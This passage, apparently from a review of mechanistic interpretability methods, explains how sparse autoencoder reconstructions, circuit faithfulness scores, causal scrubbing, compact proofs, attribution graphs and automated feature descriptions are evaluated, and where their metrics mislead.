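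In these layers, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along the first principal component (PC1), the single direction in which activations vary most. Squared error along PC1 and squared error in all other directions add up, so the total FVU is a weighted average. If w is PC1's share of the variance,

FVU_total = w × FVU_PC1 + (1 − w) × FVU_rest.

The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost exactly, which makes the first term negligible, so

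FVU_rest ≈ FVU_total / (1 − w).

For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, the share of variance along PC1 (w) was 0.99888 and the total FVU was 0.00037, so the SAE explained 99.96% of the variance. But the other directions together held only 0.00112 of the variance, and the SAE failed to reconstruct a third of that (0.00037/0.00112 = 0.33). This fraction is about 890 times the total FVU.

The table gives results for four of the models. "Bypass" is Delisle and Tan's proposed correction, and the last two columns give the increase in loss in nats.

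| Model | Variance on PC1 | FVE | Missing outside PC1 | Missing with bypass | Loss increase | Loss increase with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 21.8% | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 99.56% | 14.1% | 13.7% | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.74% | 99.17% | 25.5% | 24.3% | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.29% | 93.33% | 21.7% | 21.5% | 0.080 | 0.078 |

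Among the nine models for which Delisle and Tan give these figures, Qwen's SAEs have the highest FVE but also the largest share missing outside PC1, so choosing the SAEs with the highest FVE would mean choosing the worst by the other measure. Gemma-2-9B's SAEs have the lowest FVE but rank fifth when PC1 is left out.

PC1 still matters to the model. When Delisle and Tan removed the PC1 part of Qwen's 50 most important features all at once, the loss rose by 4.4 nats, compared with 2.0 nats when they removed only the part outside PC1. A reconstruction without PC1 would be useless to the running model. But the total FVE barely separates one SAE from another, because PC1 is easy to reconstruct and nearly every SAE gets credit for it. The differences between SAEs appear only in the third or fourth decimal place.

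### Importance rankings that change from run to run

Massive activations also affect a common way of ranking features by importance, in which researchers set each feature to zero in the reconstruction and record how much the loss rises. Delisle and Tan checked whether the top 50 features recurred when they trained the SAE again from a different starting point. They counted a feature as recurring if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of any feature in the other SAE. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no such match, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

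Their explanation is that an SAE can build PC1 in infinitely many ways. Call PC1's direction v and suppose that an activation is 100 units along it. One feature that points along v can reconstruct the activation. Two features can also reconstruct it by contributing 50v + 245u and 50v − 245u, where u is a direction at right angles to v, because the u parts cancel. Removing one of the pair leaves an error of length about 250, while removing both leaves an error of only 100. Each feature therefore looks vital when removed alone, although another training run could have used a different u or no such pair.

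Several tests support this account. Removing only the part of each top feature outside PC1 left the reconstruction of PC1 intact, but reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage in four models. If the account is right, penalising feature strength should also help, because the pair needs a total strength of 500 to do what one aligned feature does with 100. Adding such a penalty in GPT-2 raised the share of recurring top-50 features from 6.4% to 94.9%, and changed the reconstruction error and the number of active features by less than 1%. TopK training had dropped this penalty because it makes reconstructions too short.

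The choice of baseline also matters here. When Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's strength with another positive value that the feature takes elsewhere, rather than zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred even without any correction. Only 27.5% did in Pythia-1.4B, an openly released research model, so zero ablation is not the whole cause.

### Sending PC1 separately

As a correction, Delisle and Tan subtract each activation's component along PC1 before training the SAE. The SAE learns to reconstruct what remains, and they add the component back before the vector returns to the language model. The summary is in effect 64 features and one extra number.

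In the seven models where important features had been less reproducible than average, bypass raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred. The share rose from 38% to 84% in the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, which was tested with only two runs, and from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5% in the others. The error outside PC1 fell in every model with a reported figure, by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the others. In Qwen, the increase in loss fell by 44%, but the FVE only rose from 99.963% to 99.976%, a change too small to stand out in a table of FVE scores.

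The extra number explains little of Qwen's improvement, since an SAE with 63 active features plus the PC1 component kept 99.4% of the gain. The improvement comes mainly from freeing features that were used to rebuild PC1. On tokens with massive activations, the standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 active features to do this.

For an existing SAE, Delisle and Tan suggest leaving features that are partly aligned with PC1 out of the importance ranking. This excluded 0.7% to 3.9% of the features in use, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recurred. It does not change the reconstruction.

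Neither remedy makes SAEs reproducible in general. Across whole dictionaries, between 44% and 68% of features recurred with bypass, about as many as without it. The 33% figure comes from SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained themselves, on activations centred but not scaled. In dictionaries released by other groups, the size of the effect depends heavily on preprocessing. The error outside PC1 was typically 1.02 to 1.05 times the total FVU for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, but about twice the total for the newer Gemma Scope 2. For Qwen Scope it was 99 times the total, but fell to about 1.03 times after Delisle and Tan excluded the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths.

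OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionary is the clearest case, because the same SAE gave a ratio of 1.03 on activations scaled to length 1, as in training, and 10.9 on the original activations. A paper that reports an FVE therefore needs to state how the activations were scaled and which tokens were left out.

FVE can also lead researchers to choose the wrong method. In Qwen, whitening, which rescales activations so that all directions have similar variance, reduced the error outside PC1 by 39.4%, slightly more than bypass did in the same comparison. But it raised the total FVU to 2.4 times its standard value, so a researcher who looked only at the total would have concluded that whitening made the SAE much worse.

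### Rare inputs and small directions

An SAE can have a good average score and still fail completely on rare inputs. Suppose one activation in 10,000 comes from a request to forge a document, and an SAE loses everything about those activations. If they have typical variance, the FVE falls by 0.01 percentage points. If the loss on the affected tokens rises by 5 nats, the average loss rises by 0.0005 nats, far less than the increase that using an SAE ordinarily causes.

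Tokens with massive activations made up 1.9% of the tokens that Delisle and Tan tested in Qwen, but they accounted for about a quarter of the standard SAE's squared error outside PC1. Their average error was 18 times that of other tokens. But in GPT-2, these tokens had less error than ordinary ones.

Researchers also decide which inputs enter the average. Lieberum and colleagues left out special tokens such as the marker at the start of a text. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, discarded the first 200 tokens of every passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. Both choices are reasonable, but the resulting scores leave out part of the text a model processes. Percentiles can reveal large errors that an average hides, and Gurnee reports the 99.9th percentile of KL divergence next to the mean.

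Squared error can also be low even when a reconstruction loses a direction with little variance but a large effect on the output, like the rhyme in the earlier three-direction example. One response is to train end-to-end SAEs, which learn to minimise the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the reconstruction. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) compares them with ordinary SAEs. End-to-end SAEs tend to have a high squared error and a low KL divergence, so much of an activation's variance must matter little for the next token.

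However, a low KL divergence does not prove that the summary has captured the model's original computation, because an end-to-end SAE might produce vectors that lead later layers to the right output in a different way. A second version of the method therefore also penalises differences between the activations in later layers.

### Errors worse than random noise

Gurnee tested in GPT-2 small how much the direction of an error matters when its length is fixed. He replaced each activation first with its SAE reconstruction, then with a random vector at the same distance from the activation. Across two million tokens, the SAE reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random vectors, depending on the layer. For SAEs on the attention output, the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7.

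Gurnee ruled out two simple explanations for the damage. Shortening the original activation to the length of its reconstruction hardly changed the output, so the damage came from the direction of the error. Nor did it depend on errors at many tokens reinforcing each other, since replacing a single token's activation still gave at least twice the KL divergence at that token. The whole distribution had shifted, so a few outliers did not explain the higher average. The size of the gap varied greatly, though. When Gurnee compared individual reconstructions with 500 random vectors each, many did about as much damage as a typical random vector and many did far more.

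Gurnee called SAE errors pathological, but suspected that random vectors might be a bad baseline. A random error in 768 dimensions is spread over all of them. If later layers respond strongly to only 50 directions, those directions contain on average 6.5% of the error's squared length, and most of the rest has little effect. An SAE error lies in directions in which activations vary. Any good compression method would leave errors of this kind, because it can perfectly reconstruct a direction in which activations never vary without using any capacity.

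Lee and Heimersheim tested the suspicion later the same year. They confirmed Gurnee's result with random vectors, then tried two more realistic kinds of error, the difference between two real activations and the difference between two artificial activations with the same means and correlations as real ones. Both kinds generally caused about as much KL divergence as SAE errors of the same length. The match was close at layer 6 but varied considerably between layers, and they don't explain why. Engels and colleagues write that the effect disappears, which is a somewhat stronger claim than Lee and Heimersheim make.

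The reply removes most of the reason to call SAE errors pathological. Gurnee's measurements still stand, and they show that testing a model with random noise overstates how well it will tolerate a reconstruction with the same MSE. Realistic noise is a better baseline and is easy to generate from a sample of activations.

One commenter on Gurnee's post suggested that the excess damage might be a good sign. If an SAE has found the directions that later layers use, small mistakes in its feature strengths will fall along those directions. Lee and Heimersheim provide mixed evidence for this. Pushing an activation along an SAE feature always changed the output more than pushing it in a random direction, but only sometimes more than pushing it in the more realistic directions. SAE features had a larger effect in SAEs with fewer active features.

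The damage also doesn't grow in proportion to the length of the error. Lee and Heimersheim found that as an activation moves away from its original value, KL divergence typically stays low at first, forming a plateau, and then climbs. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes artificial activations built by combining SAE features with realistic statistics. These resembled real activations more closely than cruder combinations did, but had no such plateau around them. The model evidently responds to some property of its own activations that a plausible list of features doesn't reproduce, and no measure of distance between vectors would reveal this.

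### The predictable part of the error

Engels and colleagues found that the errors of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B are not random, because they can be partly predicted from the original activation. They fitted a linear formula that predicts the error vector from the activation. On activations not used for fitting, it explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. A similar formula for the squared length of the error mostly explained between 70% and 95%. The SAEs were therefore missing much of the same content every time. The predicted error pointed in a substantially different direction from the activation, so the SAEs had not simply learned to make every reconstruction too short.

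Some of this predictability is to be expected from any summary with too few bits to capture the whole activation, although Engels and colleagues describe it as surprising. If a code drops a direction entirely, its error in that direction is perfectly predictable from the activation. Even for the ideal 3-bit code in the three-direction example, a linear formula would explain 44% of the error. Predictable errors therefore don't by themselves show that an SAE is badly trained, but they do mean that averaging over more examples will not recover the missing content.

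Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small SAE's errors by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's errors well. If a small SAE reconstructs some kind of text poorly, a larger one will probably also reconstruct that text worse than other text, even if its average score is better.

The part of the error that the linear formula cannot predict seems to differ in kind from the part it can. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part, the SAE for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable on an automated test. These modest differences suggest that the unpredictable part contains fewer features that a larger dictionary could still learn. Both parts affect the model's performance, since putting either one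 back into the reconstruction recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to that part's size.

At the middle layers Engels and colleagues examined most closely, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided that the number of active features stayed the same. A slower and more thorough method of choosing the active features reduced the total FVU by 3% to 5% but left this part almost unchanged. Gao and colleagues had also found that their error curves fitted much better with a constant term that does not shrink as dictionaries grow. Engels and colleagues extrapolate that larger dictionaries alone may never eliminate the unpredictable part. This is still a hypothesis, and at the other layers they tested, the unpredictable part seemed to shrink somewhat with dictionary size.

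## How is a simplified account of a mechanism scored against the full model?

A reconstruction score applies to one place in a model, whereas an account of a mechanism describes how components in different layers work together to produce a behaviour. Such an account is usually a circuit, a small subset of the model's attention heads, feed-forward networks and connections that researchers claim is mainly responsible for the behaviour.

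To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The best-studied example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". They call this task indirect object identification (IOI). Researchers call the scores that enter the softmax logits, and the logit difference is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. If M is the full model and F is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, then

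logit difference recovered = [F(Mary) − F(John)] / [M(Mary) − M(John)] × 100%.

Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a logit of 16 and "John" a logit of 12.5, while the ablated model gives them 14 and 11.2. The differences are 3.5 and 2.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the full model's logit difference. After the softmax, "Mary" is about 33 times as likely as "John" in the full model, but only about 16 times as likely in the ablated model.

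The formula ignores every word except the two names, so a circuit that gave "the" a much higher probability than either name could also score 80%. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but that the right name's average probability is only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7% for the model on this task, presumably because it counts an answer as correct only if the right name is more probable than every other token.

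Circuit researchers usually call the recovered share "faithfulness", but it measures fidelity because it compares only outputs. A circuit can reproduce the full model's output even if the researchers are wrong about what the circuit's parts do.

### Twenty-six heads and their substitutes

The IOI circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. According to Wang and colleagues, some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from that name, and "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name to the output. To test this, they replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar. The average logit difference was then 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56.

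The test left every feed-forward network in place, although ablating all those after the first layer makes the model fail at the task. The 87% score therefore includes the contribution of a large part of the model that the account does not explain.

The model also has backup heads. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because these other heads took over. A simpler circuit without the backups, and without the "negative" heads that make the right name less likely, scored about as well as the full circuit.

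They therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checks that the two still behave alike. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups, but the simpler circuit failed. When they searched for the most damaging sets, however, they found a gap of 3.09 between the 26-head circuit and the full model, nearly as large as the original logit difference. The simpler circuit did similarly badly.

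Better evidence for the account came from testing a prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. In such passages, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% in control passages that mentioned the subject a third time instead. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

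### The same circuit under different tests

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. The studies differed in whether they ablated whole components or single connections, what they replaced the original activations with, and whether they did this at every token or only some.

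Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the IOI circuit's score substantially. Replacing activations with those from one other sentence, rather than an average, lowered it, as did ablating at every token position. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, with specific connections at specific tokens, had a median score well above 100%.

A score above 100% means that the ablated model favours the right answer more strongly than the full model. This can happen when the ablation removes components that push the output away from the right answer, such as the negative heads. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 348% for one circuit in a small Pythia model and 7% for another in Gemma. As the circuit grew to include more features, the score approached 100% slowly and unevenly, so a good score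 at a single circuit size may be luck.

Averaging over prompts can hide a circuit's errors on individual prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 2, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. The circuit scores 50% on the first prompt and 200% on the second. But both average differences are 3, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 100%. Averaging the two percentages instead gives 125%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging percentages also gave substantially higher scores for the real circuit.

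The score on a single prompt can become very large when the full model's logit difference between the two names is close to zero. If that difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%. Miller and colleagues found outliers of this size, and scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

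Some of this sensitivity is legitimate, because the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that was compiled from a known program rather than trained. One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing, and the circuit can leave the connection out, but setting the activation to zero destroys the information, so the circuit must include the connection. Three automatic circuit-finding methods had failed to recover the supposedly true circuit fully, but all three succeeded once Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the circuit and to search for it.

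The same choice arises for IOI. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants to include the mechanism that decides a name should come next, while mean ablation takes that decision as given. But this choice does not justify differences in score that come only from the order of averaging.

### Scoring circuits of many sizes

*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, scores a method for finding circuits over a range of sizes. If f(k) is the recovered share for a circuit with a proportion k of the model's connections, its two scores are

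CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk,

with k running from 0 to 1. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits that do the task well, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) rewards circuits that match the model, and zero is best. If circuits of three equally spaced sizes recover 50%, 150% and 100%, the CPR is about 1 and the CMD about 0.33. The CMD counts the overshoot as an error, although opposite errors on different prompts can still cancel if f is itself an average.

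*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CMD for explaining the whole algorithm behind a behaviour, including an undesirable one. However, *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) notes that CMD can penalise a method for correctly finding components that work against the right answer. Such a method includes these components in small circuits because their effects are large, and including them lowers f. CMD is still used, for example in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which compares methods on Llama 3.1.

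Another approach compares the whole output instead of a chosen pair of answers. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) look for the part of a given size that best approximates the full model's output. They find that a small part, mostly in early layers, can reconstruct the head of the output distribution (the most probable tokens).

### Swapping activations that should be equivalent

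Unlike these scores, causal scrubbing tests the researchers' claims about what each component does. The method, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in 2022, swaps activations that the account treats as interchangeable.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* gives the example of a model that takes three numbers as input. In the simplified account, component A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, D outputs whether either check succeeded, and C is irrelevant. When the model runs on (5, 6, 7), the test may replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also above 3. It may take C's activation from any input. The test works back from the output to the inputs, making every swap the account permits and choosing the replacements at random. If the account is right, performance should hardly change.

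Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Scores were scaled so that 100% is the normal model's loss and 0% is the loss with randomly shuffled labels. An account of which heads matter scored 88% when combined with one detailed claim about how some of them work, 84% with another, and 72% with both. A more specific account permits more swaps, so it has more chances to fail. An account that restated the whole model would score 100%. A causal scrubbing score therefore means little without some measure of how much the account claims.

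The test also showed that a popular account of induction heads was too simple. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it will come next. In a two-layer language model, the simplest version of this account recovered only 35% of the performance. When Redwood Research extended the account to let information flow along several more paths, it recovered 86%.

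A false account can still pass the test. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test cannot show which one a component detects. An account that leaves out components that push the model away from the right answer may also score too well, because the swaps disrupt those components. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add detail to the account wherever this would change the score most.

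Buck Shlegeris, one of the post's authors, later wrote in a comment that the results had helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. He doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy scale. Another commenter replied that the method had confirmed several accounts of small models.

### Proofs about a model's accuracy

A stricter test can be to use the simplified account in a mathematical proof about the full model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models do this by attending much more to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Gross and colleagues used this account to prove lower bounds on each model's accuracy.

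The simplest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. Shorter proofs check fewer cases and rely on the simplified account for the rest. Where the account doesn't explain part of the model, the bound must allow for the worst case, which Gross and colleagues describe as an ablation that sets the unexplained parts to their most harmful values. They measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the bound.

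| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the full account | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Use the full account, without one refinement | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The first shortening of the proof, by a factor of about four million, lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next, by a factor of 16, lowers it by another 25. The models are still 99.9% accurate, so the drop comes from what the proof cannot establish. The refinement in the table separates a quantity's average from its small variations before assuming the worst about each, and omitting it halves the guaranteed accuracy. A loose bound can therefore result from crude mathematics as well as from a poor account of the mechanism.

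The bounds appear to reflect how good the account is. Among proofs of the same type, guarantees tended to be higher for models whose attention more closely fitted the simple pattern in which larger numbers get more attention.

Small unexplained errors add up because a proof can't rely on them cancelling. Suppose 100 unexplained parts each push the right answer's score up or down by 0.1. If the pushes are independent, their total is usually around 1. But unless the proof rules out all 100 pushing the same way, it has to allow for a total of 10, which could easily reverse the model's answer.

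Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when simplifying the attention pattern. Its main component was about 620 times as large as the next, so dropping the rest caused little actual error. But the pattern is the product of several matrices, and when they simplified each one separately to shorten the proof, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice, and suggest arguing about typical errors instead of worst-case ones. They have tested their proof method only on toy models without feed-forward networks.

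### Error nodes in attribution graphs

For larger models, Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) builds a separate account for each prompt. It replaces the feed-forward networks with a cross-layer transcoder, a network that approximates their outputs with sparse features. The resulting attribution graph shows how strongly input tokens and features influence one another and the output. Error nodes in the graph represent whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, according to the documentation of the software package *circuit-tracer*.

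The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the input tokens to the output without passing through an error node. Comparing the graph's output with the model's would reveal nothing, because the error nodes make up the difference. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, with more weight on nodes that affect the output more.

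The completeness and replacement scores diverge as chains get longer. If every node receives 90% of its input from features or tokens and 10% from errors, completeness is 90%. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, for a two-step path from token to feature to output, and 35% for a ten-step path. Even with a perfect replacement score, the graph would not explain how attention heads choose tokens, because the transcoder replaces only the feed-forward networks. Neither score measures whether a feature's label is right. *circuit-tracer* therefore also lets researchers set a feature to a new value and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

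### A requirement for every part

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, combine the length of an account with its accuracy. Writing L for a length in bits, they divide the cost of describing a model's behaviour into

L(behaviour) = L(account) + L(behaviour | account).

The first term is the account's complexity. The second, labelled faithfulness, is the number of bits needed to correct the account's errors, so lower is better. They look for the shortest account whose error stays within a set limit, as in rate-distortion theory, rather than minimising the sum of the two terms.

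Gauderis and colleagues apply the limit to every component that the account explains, as well as to the output. A description of a name mover head would have to be detailed enough to reconstruct what that head does, so "a mathematical function" would be true but useless. This is a much stricter requirement than recovering a logit difference. They argue that the behaviour of the whole then follows from its parts. This holds if each part is exact, but if each is allowed a small error, the errors can build up, as they do in compact proofs.

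The paper also gives a condition for when dividing a model into simpler parts helps. The bits saved in describing the parts must at least equal any extra bits needed to interpret them. If a new division saves 200 bits but its parts take 300 more bits to interpret, the account becomes 100 bits longer. The number of bits needed for interpretation depends on the reader, and the paper includes no experiment that measures it.

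*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a related theory of when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network. Gauderis and colleagues cite a result that limits such theories. Without the assumption that a network represents concepts linearly, a researcher can match any algorithm to any network.

### Accounts written by AI agents

Language models can now run the experiments and write the accounts. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each component did. GPT-5 judged whether the agent's answers matched those of the original researchers. The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and could not run its own experiments.

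Agreement with published work was weak evidence because Claude could list the heads of the IOI circuit and their roles from memory. To test whether it relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed random noise into the experimental results. Accuracy fell sharply only when noise made up more than 70% of the mixture. This suggests that Claude used the results to some extent, but accuracy could have held up at lower noise levels because of memory or because patterns in the results survived the noise.

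Published accounts of a mechanism can also be wrong. Earlier researchers labelled one head in a Pythia model a "previous-token head", but the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of 150 examples.

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a score that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when heads in the same group are more interchangeable than heads in different groups. For the IOI circuit in GPT-2, the human researchers' groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. On a task involving coloured objects, even the human groups scored only 0.02. The score also measures only the grouping, so an agent that grouped the right heads but described their function incorrectly would not score any lower.

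## How well does a one-sentence description stand for a feature?

Every account of a circuit relies on descriptions of its parts, such as "previous-token head", and SAE features need the same kind of label. A feature's description is usually a claim about when the feature fires, meaning when its strength is above zero. Researchers can test the description by using it to predict where the feature will fire in new text, then checking the predictions. Here fidelity and faithfulness nearly coincide, because the description is true to the extent that its predictions are right. The result still depends heavily on which text and score the researchers choose.

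### Simulating a feature

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced simulation scoring for neurons, the individual units of a feed-forward network. One language model reads passages along with the neuron's activation at each token and writes a short description. A second model, the simulator, reads only the description and some passages, and predicts how strongly the neuron fires at each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted strengths s and the true strengths a:

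r = E[(s − s̄)(a − ā)] / (σ_s σ_a),

where the bars stand for means and σ for standard deviations. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

OpenAI reports using GPT-4 to write a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons in a GPT-2 model. Over 1,000 of the descriptions, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which no short description can cover. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) found that descriptions of SAE features scored significantly higher than descriptions of neurons.

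### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is expensive because the simulator must make a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues proposed cheaper tests made up of yes-or-no questions. In detection, a language model is given the description and a whole passage, and judges whether the feature fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some of the passage's tokens are marked, and the model judges whether the feature fires on those tokens. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, scoring 100,000 features costs about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing and $3,600 by the cheaper form of simulation.

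A description can score well on detection by identifying the right kind of passage, even if it is wrong about the token. It scores well on fuzzing by identifying the right tokens, so a description that names a common word but leaves out the necessary context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Simulation mostly tests the same thing as fuzzing, because a feature's strength is zero at nearly every token. When people rated 81 descriptions against passages, their ratings correlated best with fuzzing (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

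All of these scores can miss a description that is too broad. Gao and colleagues give the example of a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The description "the word 'stop'" gets a high simulation score, although it is wrong about every other use of the word. Detection would catch the mistake only if the test included passages such as "the bus stop", and few randomly chosen passages contain the word.

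### A thousand active tokens in a million

Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 of a million tokens, and the predictions from its description correctly flag half of these and wrongly flag 1% of the rest. That gives 500 hits and 9,990 false alarms. Precision, the share of flagged tokens on which the feature fires, is 500/10,490, or about 4.8%. Recall, the share of tokens on which the feature fires that are flagged, is 50%.

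A balanced test uses equal numbers of firing and non-firing tokens. The same predictions are then right on 50% of the firing tokens and 99% of the non-firing tokens, for an accuracy of 74.5%. Someone who sees only this figure would think the description was fairly good, although more than 95% of its positive predictions on ordinary text are wrong.

The table adds a second, better description, whose predictions include all 1,000 tokens but also 1,000 others. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

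| Measure | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all tokens | 98.95% | 99.9% |
| Accuracy on a balanced test | 74.5% | 99.95% |
| Precision | 4.8% | 50% |
| F1 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Correlation on a balanced test | 0.56 | 0.999 |
| Correlation on all tokens | 0.15 | 0.71 |

Plain accuracy is useless here, because a description that never predicts firing would also score 99.9%. Balanced accuracy solves that problem but barely penalises the second description for its false alarms, even though they make up half of its positive predictions.

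Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, turned this into a general check on scores. Their extra labels test starts from the correct labels for a concept and adds an equal number of false ones at random. Their missing labels test deletes half of the correct labels. A usable score should fall noticeably in both tests. Of 18 scores, only five passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity and two other measures that penalise false alarms on rare concepts. Balanced accuracy failed the extra labels test. Scores failed mostly on rare concepts, and SAE training deliberately makes features rare.

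### The strongest activations

Researchers often test a description on passages where the feature fires most strongly, since a random sample would contain few cases of firing. But these passages are usually the easiest to describe. Suppose predictions from the first description above catch 95% of the strongest tenth of activations and 45% of the rest, or 50% overall. A balanced test would then give an accuracy of 97% if its firing tokens came only from the strongest tenth, compared with 74.5% if they were sampled from all activations.

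Simulation scoring commonly uses a mix of random passages and those with the strongest activations. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a version with 25 inputs of each kind. Correlation had passed both of their tests on a uniform sample, but it failed the extra labels test on this mix. The 25 random inputs are too few to reveal many false alarms. If the false-alarm rate is 1%, they will contain none 78% of the time.

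The choice of passages also affects what the description says. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from the strongest examples were concise and specific but often failed on weaker activations. Descriptions written from the whole range covered more cases but were sometimes too broad. A test on the strongest activations alone would miss the failures on weaker ones. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used a sample that mixed the strongest activations with others. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later found that even the earlier paper's most confident descriptions had high error rates.

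### Replacing a layer's features with descriptions

Another way to test descriptions is to simulate all of a layer's features from them, decode the result into an activation and run the model on it. Gao and colleagues tried this in GPT-2 small with simple patterns of words instead of English sentences. They point out that the resulting loss reflects both precision and recall, so nobody has to decide how to weigh them.

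The research group EleutherAI used English descriptions of features to simulate the feature values of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) at layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B. The SAE has about 131,000 features, of which around 50 are active at any token. In preliminary experiments, replacing the whole encoder with simulated values almost completely destroyed the model's performance. The group then divided the problem into identifying the active features, identifying the inactive ones, and predicting how strong the active ones are.

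On the first subproblem, Llama 3.1 8B identified 42% of the active features from descriptions written across the whole range of activations, and 34% from descriptions based on the strongest examples. A 70-billion-parameter model reached only 44%. Giving the smaller model each description's fuzzing score raised the figure to 58%, presumably because the scores indicated which descriptions were reliable.

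Inactive features were the larger obstacle. The model correctly rejected about 90% of them, but with 131,000 features, the other 10% produced about 13,000 false alarms, compared with roughly 20 correct identifications. EleutherAI estimate that the model would have to reject at least 99.9% of inactive features. Keeping only predictions made with over 99.9% confidence didn't solve the problem, because about 170 features remained and these almost never included an active one.

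EleutherAI report an F1 of 0.24 for the 42% result, but their test included only 1,000 inactive features per passage. If the error rates stayed the same over the whole dictionary, F1 would be about 0.003.

Predictions of strength were also poor, even for features known to be active. Their correlation with the true values was between 0.16 and 0.21.

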